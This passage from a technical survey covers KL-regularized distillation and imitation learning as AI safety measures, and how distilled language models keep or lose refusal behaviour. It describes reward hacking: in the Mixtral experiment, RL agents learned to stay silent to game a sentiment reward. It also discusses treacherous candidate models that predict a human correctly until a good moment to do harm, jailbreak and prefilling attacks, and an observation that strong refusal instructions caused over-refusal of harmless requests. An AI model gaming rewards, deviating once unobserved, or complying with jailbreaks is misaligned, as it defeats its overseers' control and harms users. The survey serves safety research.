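This is only 9.2 nats if the student deletes files once in 10,000 runs. The same policy's divergence from a teacher that never deletes files is infinite, so regularizing to the teacher itself would have ruled that policy out.

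A penalty works much like a limit. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the multiplier of about 22,000 found earlier would turn a deletion rate of one in a million into about 2%. A leak that is negligible when the student acts alone can therefore become a serious risk when the student is the starting point for reinforcement learning.

### Situations that have never arisen before

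The main theorem of Cohen, Bengio and colleagues concerns an imitator whose candidates include every program that could compute the trusted policy. A program's prior weight is 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, so shorter programs get more weight. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly.

Suppose an event occurs for the first time. For any level of expected reward below the maximum, the theorem states that some policy exceeds it with a limited reverse KL from the imitator over the rest of its run. The proof gives a limit of

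Δ × ln 2 nats

although the theorem itself states a limit about twice as large. Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward function and a number that fixes the target reward, plus a constant for the code that searches for a policy. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program on the list. Write another that behaves identically until the event happens, and from then on pursues the reward.
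2. The new program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so the training data has not changed their relative weights.
4. Repeat this for every program. Together, the programs that switch hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, so the imitator gives every sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

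The limit doesn't depend on how the trusted policy usually behaves or grow with the number of steps that remain. A Δ of 1,000 bits is 693 nats, or about 0.0007 nats per token for an agent that writes a million tokens. A policy could imitate its base with no KL divergence until something new happened, then use its whole KL allowance to pursue the reward.

More training data helps only by using up the simple events, so that the next new event takes more bits to describe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "step T arrives", where T may be a huge number with a short description, such as 10^100. No real agent will reach that step, so this result alone doesn't show that simple new events are common in practice. The paper also cites the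 experience of self-driving car developers, which is better evidence because the cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

The theorem shows that a harmful policy can satisfy the constraint, but not that reinforcement learning would find it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but argue that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about learners that become more careful and open-minded.

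Some neural networks have the opposite problem. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) fitted normal distributions to experts' actions by maximum likelihood. The predicted variance collapsed towards zero away from the demonstrations, so the imitators were most confident where they had no data. The KL penalty then pulls the new policy strongly towards predictions that may be wrong. A difference of one unit between the two policies' average actions adds half a nat to the penalty when the imitator's standard deviation is 1, and 5,000 nats when it is 0.01. They fixed this by using a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from its data. Regularizing to an imitator can therefore fail in new situations because the imitator allows too many actions or because it puts nearly all its probability on the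 wrong one.

### Why a limit on total variation does worse

Limiting total variation instead of KL would make the problem worse, even with a perfect copy of the teacher. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize the reward. If it raised the probability of any inferior action, shifting a little of that probability to a better action would increase the reward without increasing the total variation.

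Suppose the disk assistant's reward is the amount of space it frees, and deletion frees the most. With a total variation limit of 0.05, the best policy deletes files in 5% of runs, although the teacher it starts from never does. Total variation increases by the same amount whether probability moves onto an action the teacher never takes or onto a common one. A finite limit on reverse KL from the same teacher would allow no deletions.

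### The Mixtral experiment

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a tutor in a written conversation. Mixtral played the pupil and was also the agent's base policy. After each of the pupil's replies, another model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

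The usual fixed penalty per token did not work well because the reward far outweighed it once the agent found a high-reward strategy. A penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers instead built a policy network whose total KL per conversation could not exceed a limit, set at 10 nats in four training runs and 20 nats in three. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

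The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent tutor tends to get a silent pupil, and an empty reply counts as neutral and receives a reward of 0.5. Short turns also fit more replies into the conversation. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent diverged from Mixtral mostly in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral also predicted silence, so continuing added little divergence. The agent diverged once more to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, the agent used the same strategy but maintained it less reliably.

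GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the agent that had moved less far from Mixtral:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

The researchers then doubled the length of the conversation and kept the limit on total KL the same, which halved the average KL per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with a limit of 20. They conclude that developers should consider total KL, because an agent can depart from the base model once to start a pattern that the base model then continues.

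They also argue that the agents moved further from real conversations than from Mixtral. With a KL allowance of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that Mixtral does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. They find it implausible that one real tutor in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a pupil who writes "I didn't want to bother you". This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure it, and Mixtral's training text may include broken transcripts with many empty turns. The theorem also relies on policies that earn nearly the maximum reward always being simple, which the experiment did not test. The experiment does show that, with a modest KL allowance, an optimizer can turn a rare, simple behaviour of an imitator into the agent's main behaviour.

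### Acting only where the candidates agree

The imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda avoids leaks by refusing to average over its candidates. It asks the teacher instead. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the candidates by their current weights and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. At most 1/α candidates can pass this test.
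2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept candidates gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability, θ, it asks the teacher to choose.
4. If the teacher chose, it updates the weights. Its own choices are not evidence about the teacher, so they change nothing.

Suppose the disk imitator has kept two candidates with equal weight. One archives, asks the user and deletes with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, like the real teacher. The other's probabilities are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. A Bayesian average of the two would delete files 5% of the time. The cautious imitator archives with probability 0.54, asks the user with probability 0.36 and never deletes. It hands the decision to the teacher with the remaining probability of 0.10. When the teacher's choices are included, the total probabilities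 of archiving and asking the user are exactly 0.6 and 0.4.

As long as the real teacher is among the kept candidates, the lowest probability for an action can't exceed the teacher's own. Adding the teacher's share of the choices gives

probability of an action ≤ (1 + θ) × P(a | h)

An action that the teacher never takes therefore has probability zero. This also keeps the imitator on histories that the teacher could have produced, which avoids the problem of a student's first deviation leading to histories the teacher would never have reached.

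The protection is weaker for safeguards. Suppose the other candidate always archives. The lowest probabilities across the candidates are then 0.6 for archiving and 0 for asking the user, so the imitator hands 40% of its decisions to the teacher. The teacher asks the user in 40% of those, so the user is asked only 16% of the time instead of 40%. This shortfall is temporary, because the candidate that always archives drops to zero weight the first time the teacher asks the user.

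### Four guarantees

Write w for the real teacher's prior weight, t for the number of steps and s for

s = number of actions × (24/w + 12) / α³

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that, on average, the cubes of the query probabilities θ add up to at most s over an unlimited run. Queries therefore become rarer but need not stop. For example, if θ fell as 1/√t, there would still be about 2,000 queries in the first million steps.

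Another theorem is that the real teacher stays among the kept candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The proof relies on the fact that one divided by the teacher's current weight never rises on average. It starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. A smaller α makes this guarantee stronger but the limit on queries weaker. Dividing α by ten divides the bound on the chance of losing the teacher by ten and multiplies s by a thousand.

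The remaining two results assume that the teacher and the environment react in the same way whether the imitator or the teacher chose an action. Given that the teacher stays among the kept candidates, the KL bound limits the divergence from imitator to teacher, which is reverse KL, to roughly

(t² × s)^(1/3)

provided that α is much smaller than w. It rises with the two-thirds power of the number of steps, so the average per step tends to zero while the bound for the whole run keeps growing.

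The Preserving Unlikeliness theorem concerns a bad event B. Let p be its probability if the teacher acts throughout, and let q be the probability that B happens with the imitator acting and the teacher always among the kept candidates. Each step can raise the probability of a run by a factor of at most 1 + θ, and the proof combines these factors with the limit on queries to reach

q × exp[−(t² × s / q)^(1/3)] ≤ p

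Solving for q gives an upper bound that falls roughly as t² × s / [ln(1/p)]³ when p is extremely small. The bound falls this slowly because the limit on queries holds only on average. A rare bad event might consist of only the runs in which the imitator asks far more often than usual, where the factors of 1 + θ can build up.

### The travel agency

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate their imitator with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Each recommendation answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That gives 3^12 = 531,441 candidates and 17 possible actions, including doing nothing when no client has asked. The simulation lasts 2^15 = 32,768 steps, with α set to 10^−14. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly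 don't follow the right probabilities.

In 20 runs, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times on average, or 1.5% of all steps. Clients ask for a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so this was about 4% of the decisions that mattered. No client left in any of the runs, but with only 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. Any stronger assurance has to come from the theorems.

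Assume that all the candidates have equal prior weight. Then 24/w + 12 is 12,754,596, and

s = 17 × 12,754,596 × 10^42 ≈ 2.2 × 10^50

Multiplying by t², which is about 1.07 × 10^9, and taking the cube root gives 6.15 × 10^19. The Preserving Unlikeliness theorem limits q to less than 1 only if

p < exp(−6.15 × 10^19)

This is a decimal point followed by about 27 billion billion zeros. Any event that people would call rare is far more likely than that. The KL bound gives the same 6.15 × 10^19 nats, and the limit on queries is equally uninformative, because the sum of θ³ over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway.

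One step of the proof alone gives much tighter bounds. Because θ is at most 1, each step of a run at most doubles the run's probability, so q is at most 2^32,768 times p. The bound on q is therefore below 1 only when p is below about 10^−9,864, and reverse KL is at most about 22,700 nats. Both bounds are still far too weak to be useful. Even if the query probabilities in every run added up to only 487, the average number of queries, the product of the factors 1 + θ could be as large as about 10^211. The imitator would need to ask for help much less often for this argument to show that a one-in-a-million event stays rare.

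Events that never happen under the teacher are different. For them p is zero, so q is zero too, and the imitator can cause one only if the real teacher drops out of the kept candidates. The chance of that is at most

α/w = 10^−14 × 531,441 ≈ 5.3 × 10^−9

If a client always requires a Michelin star, the probability that the imitator ever recommends a restaurant without one during the run is at most about five in a billion. This bound doesn't cover a client who leaves after an unlucky series of otherwise acceptable recommendations, because the real agent could cause that too.

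### A safer base for reinforcement learning

The cautious imitator also offers a way round the failed triangle inequality. Write Q_min(a | h) for the lowest probability that the kept candidates give to an action. While the real teacher is among them, Q_min is never above P, so for any other policy R

KL(R||Q_min) ≥ KL(R||P)

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out that a limit on the left side is then also a limit on the right, so an optimizer that stays within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is also within 10 nats of the teacher. In the disk example, the Bayesian average deletes 5% of the time, so a policy that always deletes has a reverse KL of ln 20 ≈ 3 nats from it. The same policy's reverse KL from the cautious imitator is infinite.

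Q_min usually adds up to less than one, and if the candidates disagree widely, there may be no policy close to it. The optimizer must then be allowed to decline to act and, ideally, ask a person. The limit also restricts how far the optimizer can improve on the teacher. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues accept this and aim for performance that is somewhat better than human without being catastrophic. The limit still has reverse KL's weakness with events that are rare but possible under the teacher.

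### What the guarantees assume

All of this depends on realizability, the assumption that the real teacher is on the list of candidates. Without it, the candidates can all agree and be wrong. If every kept candidate wrongly gives deletion a probability of at least 1%, the imitator deletes files at least 1% of the time without asking anyone. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that any computational model will differ from a real demonstrator. They suggest that the imitator would probably be safe if the best approximation on the list rarely caused bad events, but they have not proved this. Michael Cohen announced the result in a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In that post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, he notes that the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator it models, whereas in distillation the student is normally smaller than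 the teacher.

The designer must also choose α well below w without knowing w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say that they can't offer general guidance on estimating it. If α is larger than w, the theory no longer guarantees that the teacher stays on the list. With a prior that halves for every extra bit, a teacher that takes a trillion bits to describe has a weight of about 2 to the power of minus one trillion, and the theoretical limit on queries grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w. Letting the teacher make every decision at first would help. One observation nearly doubles the teacher's weight if half the remaining weight belongs to candidates that confidently predict the wrong action, but the teacher's weight hardly changes if only one candidate errs at each step.

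In the comments on the post, the researcher Paul Christiano describes a case in which this slow elimination is dangerous. There are N decisions and N candidate models of a deterministic human, one of which is correct. On one unknown decision, all the wrong candidates predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, only one wrong candidate fails to predict the right action. The imitator can't distinguish the two kinds of decision, so it has to ask about all N, and the number of queries grows as 1/w. With as many candidates as the travel agency has, that would be 531,441 queries.

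Cohen agreed that queries could grow this fast and said that his own bound was worse, but he thought the example very unlikely in practice. Most wrong candidates would make ordinary mistakes early on, so their number would fall quickly. The remaining candidates would be mainly those that predict correctly until a good moment to do harm, and the risk would then depend on their weight relative to the truth. Cohen expected the truth to have more weight, since a treacherous candidate must predict the human correctly and also decide when to deviate. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, and that among models of a trillion bits, a treacherous one might easily be 100 bits shorter than the intended one, which would give it about 10^30 times as much weight. Neither had a way to measure the ratio. In a separate paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially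 Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and reply to several arguments that a subroutine inside one might do so.

Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, sketched a method that needs far fewer queries if one can bound the weight of the harmful candidates. Suppose the truth has a prior weight of at least δ and all harmful candidates together have at most ε. For a deterministic human who chooses between two actions, the imitator acts without asking if the candidates for one action outweigh those for the other by more than ε, or if no remaining candidate supports the other. Otherwise it asks. This takes on the order of

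log(1/ε) + ε/δ

queries. If δ is one in a million and ε is one in a hundred thousand, that is a few dozen queries instead of a million. Christiano accepted the argument for deterministic humans and expected something like (ε/δ)² for humans who act partly at random. He thought that ε/δ might well be 2^100 or more, in which case neither version would be practical. He also mentioned Kosoy's work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning under uncertainty that no single probability distribution describes, as a possible way to do without realizability, but he was unsure that it would succeed.

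The teacher must also be available whenever the imitator asks. This is easier for a large network or a search procedure than for a person, although every query reduces the compute saved by distillation. Waiting for an answer may be unsafe for a vehicle in traffic. Christiano raised the possibility that many systems would stop at once because they had all encountered the same unfamiliar situation.

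Finally, nobody can run the full method on a realistic list of candidates. The travel agency has about half a million candidates, but their weights split into twelve independent factors that are easy to update. For a large network, an ensemble of separately trained models might replace the kept candidates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite earlier driving and robotics experiments in which imitators that asked for help when an ensemble disagreed, or when they predicted a large error, performed well with few queries. All of these experiments used environments that restart after a failure.

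Cohen, Bengio and colleagues call ensembles a possible step in the right direction but hesitate to recommend them where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same data can easily share a leak. Consensus sampling, which combines several models and abstains when they disagree, has the same problem. It would not abstain if all of its models had the same one-in-ten chance of deleting the files.

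## What distilled language models have kept and lost

Most safety measurements on distilled language models count how often a model answers harmful requests that it should refuse. The share of such requests that get a harmful answer is the compliance rate, and another language model usually judges the answers. A change in this rate can bear on three different questions, which studies often mix:

- Does the student keep its teacher's safe behaviour? The baseline is the teacher's own compliance rate. The KL bounds address this question.
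- Does the student keep its own earlier safe behaviour? Most students have already learned to refuse harmful requests before distillation begins, so the baseline is the student's rate at that point.
- Does the student gain traits that nobody meant to transfer? The baseline is a student trained on similar data from a teacher without the trait.

Suppose a teacher answers 3% of harmful requests. If distillation lowers a student's rate from 12% to 8%, the student has become safer but still complies more than twice as often as its teacher. A student whose rate rises from 1% to 3% has become less safe, even though it now matches its teacher.

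### Distilling on harmless data

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three instruction-following models into smaller ones from the same families: LLaMA from 8 billion parameters to 3 billion, Gemma from 9 billion to 2 billion, and Qwen2.5 from 7 billion to 3 billion. They trained on 11,435 examples from Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions with reference answers. Half of the loss was cross-entropy on those answers and half was forward KL from the teacher.

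They also varied the format of the training text. The chat format wraps each message in special tokens that mark the speaker, and the plain format leaves them out. The standard test always used the chat format, as a deployed assistant would.

After training in the chat format, the LLaMA student's compliance rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 12.2% to 39.8%. The Gemma student's rate on another set, SORRY-Bench, rose from 16.0% to 51.4%. Both increases are measured against the student's own earlier behaviour, so they show that the students lost existing safeguards, not that they failed to copy their teachers.

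Training in the plain format did much less damage on the standard test. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2%. On HarmBench, Qwen's rate stayed at about 17.8%, compared with 30.8% after training in the chat format, but LLaMA's still reached 29.8%. The students also learned less from the plain format. The LLaMA student's answers to ordinary instructions scored 24.8 for overlap with reference answers, compared with 29.0 after training in the chat format and 19.8 before distillation.

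Budathoki and colleagues suggest training in the plain format and deploying in the chat format, but their further tests weaken the case for this. When tested in the plain format, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before distillation. The Qwen student went from 44.9% to 57.7%, which was worse than the 54.1% of the student trained in the chat format. Some of the damage therefore remained in the plain format, which the standard test doesn't cover. A user who can send text to the model without the chat tokens would encounter it.

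The same caution applies to their measurements inside the networks, which they also took in the chat format. They found a direction in each student's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. After plain-format training, this direction was almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.97 to 0.99 (1 means identical). After chat-format training, the similarity was 0.53 to 0.75.

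### What the teacher contributed

It's hard to say how much of this damage came from the teacher. Fine-tuning the students on the Dolly answers without a teacher produced similar rates in several cases. In the chat format, Gemma reached 53.2% on SORRY-Bench without a teacher and 51.4% with one, and Qwen reached 31.9% on HarmBench without a teacher and 30.8% with one. LLaMA is the exception, with 22.5% on HarmBench without a teacher and 39.8% with one.

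The teachers may also have been less safe than they seem. The description of the experiment names the standard instruction-tuned models as teachers, but the detailed results label them as fine-tuned, which fits their high scores on ordinary instructions. Budathoki and colleagues report separately that chat-format fine-tuning raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's compliance rate on SORRY-Bench from about 12% to 46.4%. If that fine-tuned model was the teacher, its student's rate was only 5 points higher. The student may have copied the teacher, or the same training data may have had the same effect on both.

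The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter LLaMA teacher complied with 15.7% of HarmBench requests, so its student was far less safe than any version of the teacher. Within the same set of experiments, then, one student roughly matched its teacher's behaviour and another did not, although both lost much of their own earlier safety.

The Gemma student's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% when only the student read the chat format, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but their figures fit an interaction between the two formats better, since neither change alone did much harm.

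### Forward, reverse and combined KL on the same students

An appendix to the same paper repeats the distillation with reverse KL and with a combination of both directions. The authors use it to show that the effect of the format persists, but it also allows a direct comparison of the divergences on safety measures. These are the compliance rates after training in the chat format:

| Student and test | Before | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Combined |
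|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 30.9% | 30.3% | 30.4% |
| LLaMA, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 26.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 41.3% | 38.1% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 19.6% | 16.9% | 13.9% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.0% | 40.0% | not reported |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 29.4% | not reported |

Reverse KL damaged safety less than forward KL in all six rows. Its students also scored slightly higher on ordinary instructions, so the smaller loss of safety wasn't a result of learning less. But every reverse-KL student was still less safe than before distillation, and in three of the six rows the two directions differed by less than 1.5 points.

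In the plain format, reverse KL gave the lower rate in four of six comparisons. The only large difference was for LLaMA on HarmBench, where the rate was 12.6% with reverse KL and 29.8% with forward KL. The forward figure is suspicious because the rate fell to 23.1% when half the training examples used the chat format, which should have raised it, and to 11.4% when only the teacher read the chat format. LLaMA's HarmBench score seems to vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the divergence, so reverse KL's 13-point advantage on that test in the table may be partly luck. Its 10-point advantage for Gemma on SORRY-Bench in the table is better evidence, because the combined objective shows a similar gain there and on Gemma's other test.

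None of this tests the KL bounds, because the training data contained no harmful requests, and the loss on harmless prompts is weak evidence of how a student responds to prompts that are rare in or absent from that data. The two objectives differ here only in how their effects on harmless text generalise to harmful requests.

### Copying a safer teacher's refusals

One possible remedy is to train the student on the teacher's responses to harmful requests. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected responses from o1-mini, a proprietary OpenAI model, to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, then fine-tuned three open models on those responses. This is sampled forward KL on teacher histories, the only option available because OpenAI doesn't expose o1-mini's token probabilities.

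They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages, some of them absent from the training set:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | – |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 5.7% | 8.3% |

All three students complied more often after training, although their teacher was safer than any of them. Repeating the training with different random seeds confirmed the increases for Gemma (19.7% on average) and Qwen (8.6%). For Llama, the increase in harmful answers was not statistically significant. It gave fewer safe answers, but the judge classed most of the answers that replaced them as invalid. The students' accuracy on arithmetic word problems also fell by 5 to 8 percentage points.

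Zhang and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that a small student may learn from the teacher's borderline responses that it should engage with the request, without learning where the teacher stops. These made up 33.1% of the teacher's responses and were careful discussions close to the edge of what is acceptable, such as answers about controversial history, rather than plain refusals. The experiment supports this explanation best, because removing such responses reduced the damage and made two of the models safer than before distillation.

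There is little evidence for another explanation, that distillation amplifies the teacher's own weaknesses. A student that copied o1-mini's weaknesses exactly would comply about 3% of the time, so something else must account for the rest of the students' compliance. If distillation amplified those weaknesses, students would fail mainly on the prompts where o1-mini fails, but an overall compliance rate can't show whether they do.

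The remaining explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier learning. The drop in arithmetic and the results on the harmless Dolly data are both consistent with this. Forward KL does not protect against it, because the loss compares the student with the teacher on the training prompts and has no term for the student's earlier behaviour on other prompts.

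The results come from one teacher and one fine-tuning method. The judge, GPT-4o, comes from the same company as the teacher, although it disagreed with human raters on only 4.6% of a sample of 300 responses. The study also can't show whether full teacher probabilities would have helped.

### Methods that distil safe behaviour

Three methods from 2026 use distillation to make a model safer. All three have access to the teacher's token probabilities, and in each, the teacher and student are versions of the same model.

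*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called OPSA, in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an extra instruction. For harmful requests, the instruction says that the request is harmful and that the teacher may only refuse. For harmless requests, it says to answer helpfully. The student writes responses without seeing the instruction, and training reduces the divergence between the two models at each token. The paper presents the loss as forward KL on the student's own responses, but its main results use an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL.

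*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) also uses a frozen copy of the student as the teacher, but gives the two models different prompts. The student might receive a harmful request wrapped in a misleading story, while the teacher receives the bare request, which it usually refuses. Training uses reverse KL on the student's responses, estimated from the sampled tokens. The method also discourages sycophancy, which here means adopting a wrong answer because the user suggested it, by giving the teacher the question without the suggestion.

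In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) repair models that an attacker has compromised through fine-tuning. The student starts as the compromised model. Its teacher is the pre-attack model for harmful requests and the compromised model, which has a useful skill such as writing database queries, for ordinary tasks. Their method, ROPD, minimises forward KL over the teacher's most likely tokens, with all other tokens combined into one bucket. Despite the title, the published algorithm is off-policy, because it trains on stored examples and never samples from the student.

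| | OPSA | On-policy consistency training | ROPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories | Student's responses | Student's responses | Stored examples |
| Divergence | Half forward, half reverse KL | Reverse KL | Forward KL on top tokens, with a tail bucket |
| Source of the teacher's safety | An instruction to refuse | A prompt without the misleading material | The model before the attack |
| Main comparison | Fine-tuning on filtered refusals | Fine-tuning on fixed teacher answers | Four other repair methods |

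All three did well on their own tests. Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on its own refusals after a filter removes unsafe ones. Across five models, OPSA scored 4.0 points higher on a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer harmless requests, and 3.0 points higher on reasoning. Averaged over three tests, the compliance rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was 49.2% at the start, 13.8% after ThinkSafe and 3.9% after OPSA. ThinkSafe did slightly better on the 8-billion-parameter version, with a rate of 1.1% against OPSA's 1.9%.

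Han and colleagues report that on-policy training reduced sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for fine-tuning on fixed answers. On a fixed set of disguised harmful requests, both methods brought compliance close to zero. The researchers then trained another model to attack each student. It succeeded on about 12% and 4% of requests against two fine-tuned Qwen3 students, and on 0% and 1% against the on-policy ones. The abstract gives an average of 87% of attacks failing against the fine-tuned students, which implies a 13% success rate, but the detailed results give an average success rate of 5%, which fits the per-model figures. No successful attacks in 100 requests is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

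Guo and colleagues attacked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model through its chat format, which raised its compliance rate to 62.1%. ROPD reduced this rate to 2.4%, and the model's accuracy at writing database queries rose from 61.1% to 62.6%. The closest of the four other methods reduced compliance to 3.1%, with an accuracy of 58.2%.

### Divergence, histories or instructions

The clearest evidence on the direction of KL comes from a test in which Fu and colleagues trained the same 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each divergence, using the same data and student histories:

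| | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 11.8% | 13.6% | 15.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.3% | 8.5% | 6.4% |
| Combined safety score | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.2 |

The combined scores differ by only 0.6 points, while ThinkSafe scores about 5.5 points below the lowest. Forward KL made the model refuse more requests of every kind. The mixture falls outside the range of the two pure objectives on both rates, which suggests some of these differences are noise. The test used one model and one run for each objective, so it shows only that the direction of KL made little difference in this case.

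Here forward KL gave the lowest compliance rate, whereas it gave the highest in the experiments on harmless data. This may be because forward KL is much faster than reverse KL at raising the probability of behaviour that the student gives too little probability. In OPSA, that behaviour is refusal. In the Dolly experiments, it is answering directly in the style of the data, which may weaken refusals. If so, forward KL moves a student toward its target faster, whether or not the target is safer than the student. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

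The wording of the teacher's instruction mattered much more. Fu and colleagues compared instructions using 96 harmful prompts and varying numbers of harmless ones. The weakest instruction told the model never to comply with harmful prompts and to refuse silently. It changed only 11% of the 0.6-billion-parameter model's responses from unsafe to safe, and the student trained with it scored 64.2. The strongest instruction listed the ways of partly complying and forbade each one. It changed 77.5% of responses from unsafe to safe, and its student scored 84.4. On two other models, the stronger instruction raised the score by 10 and 12 points.

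More effective instructions also led to more refusals of harmless requests. In the paper's detailed results, the 0.6-billion-parameter student refused 0.3% of one set of harmless requests after training with the weakest instruction and 23.5% after training with the strongest. This contradicts the paper's statement that more effective instructions did not increase such refusals. A distilled student learns whatever the teacher does under the instruction it is given, including refusing too much.

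The effect of the histories is harder to isolate. OPSA differs from ThinkSafe in who writes the responses, but it also uses full token probabilities, omits the filter and gives the teacher an instruction for harmless requests. The comparison by Han and colleagues changes the histories, the divergence and the amount of training together. Their smallest Qwen3 student generated eight responses to each prompt on each of 18 passes through the data, while the fine-tuned version trained on one fixed answer per prompt on each of five passes. For this task, the fine-tuned versions of the Qwen3 and gpt-oss students also used a learning rate ten times as high, which may help explain why fine-tuning reduced gpt-oss-20b to single-digit accuracy on reasoning tests.

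The best evidence that the histories matter is which attacks OPSA students resist. OPSA did better than ThinkSafe on all five models against attacks that supply the first words of a harmful answer and leave the model to continue. The attacks' average success rate fell from 14.3% to 3.6% on one model and from 3.8% to zero on another. Imitation-learning theory predicts this difference. ThinkSafe trains on complete refusals, which never begin with a harmful answer. An OPSA student begins some harmful answers itself early in training, and the teacher's probabilities then train it to stop.

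However, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against an attack that repeatedly revises its request based on the model's answers. On the smallest Qwen3 model, this attack succeeded 33.8% of the time with OPSA and 25.8% with ThinkSafe.

ROPD gives more evidence that it matters where teacher and student are compared, even without student histories. After an attack through the chat format, Guo and colleagues repaired the model using either the chat format or a plain one. With 6,500 examples, the compliance rate in the chat format was 1.8% after the chat-format repair and 26.0% after the plain-format repair. Repair with a quarter of the data in the chat format worked far better than repair with all of it in the plain format. Their ablation varies the teachers but not the divergence, so it gives no evidence about forward versus reverse KL.

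These experiments suggest that the teacher's behaviour and the prompts used for distillation affect safety more than the direction of KL does. Training on the student's own histories probably also helps, mainly after a response has started to go wrong.

### How closely students match their teachers

A student can fail to match its teacher even when it is large enough to do so. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that distilled image classifiers disagreed with their teachers surprisingly often, even when both had the same architecture and the student could have copied the teacher exactly. They identified difficulties in optimisation as a main cause. They also found that a closer match didn't always make the student more accurate, so a developer who watches only accuracy may not notice a poor match.

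Later results on safety range from poor matches to very close ones. The Gemma student trained on o1-mini's responses ended with seven times its teacher's compliance rate. ROPD came much closer. Guo and colleagues repaired the compromised Llama 2 model in the chat format only, then tested it in three formats. These are its compliance rates beside those of the original model, which was its teacher for harmful requests:

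| Format used in the test | Original model | Repaired student |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| Chat | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| A format designed by the attacker | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The student stays within about one point of its teacher in every format. Guo and colleagues treat the jump to 19.7% in the plain format as a limit on how durable any repair can be. For ROPD, a simpler explanation is that the repair restored the behaviour of the teacher, the original model, including the weakness that model already had in the plain format.

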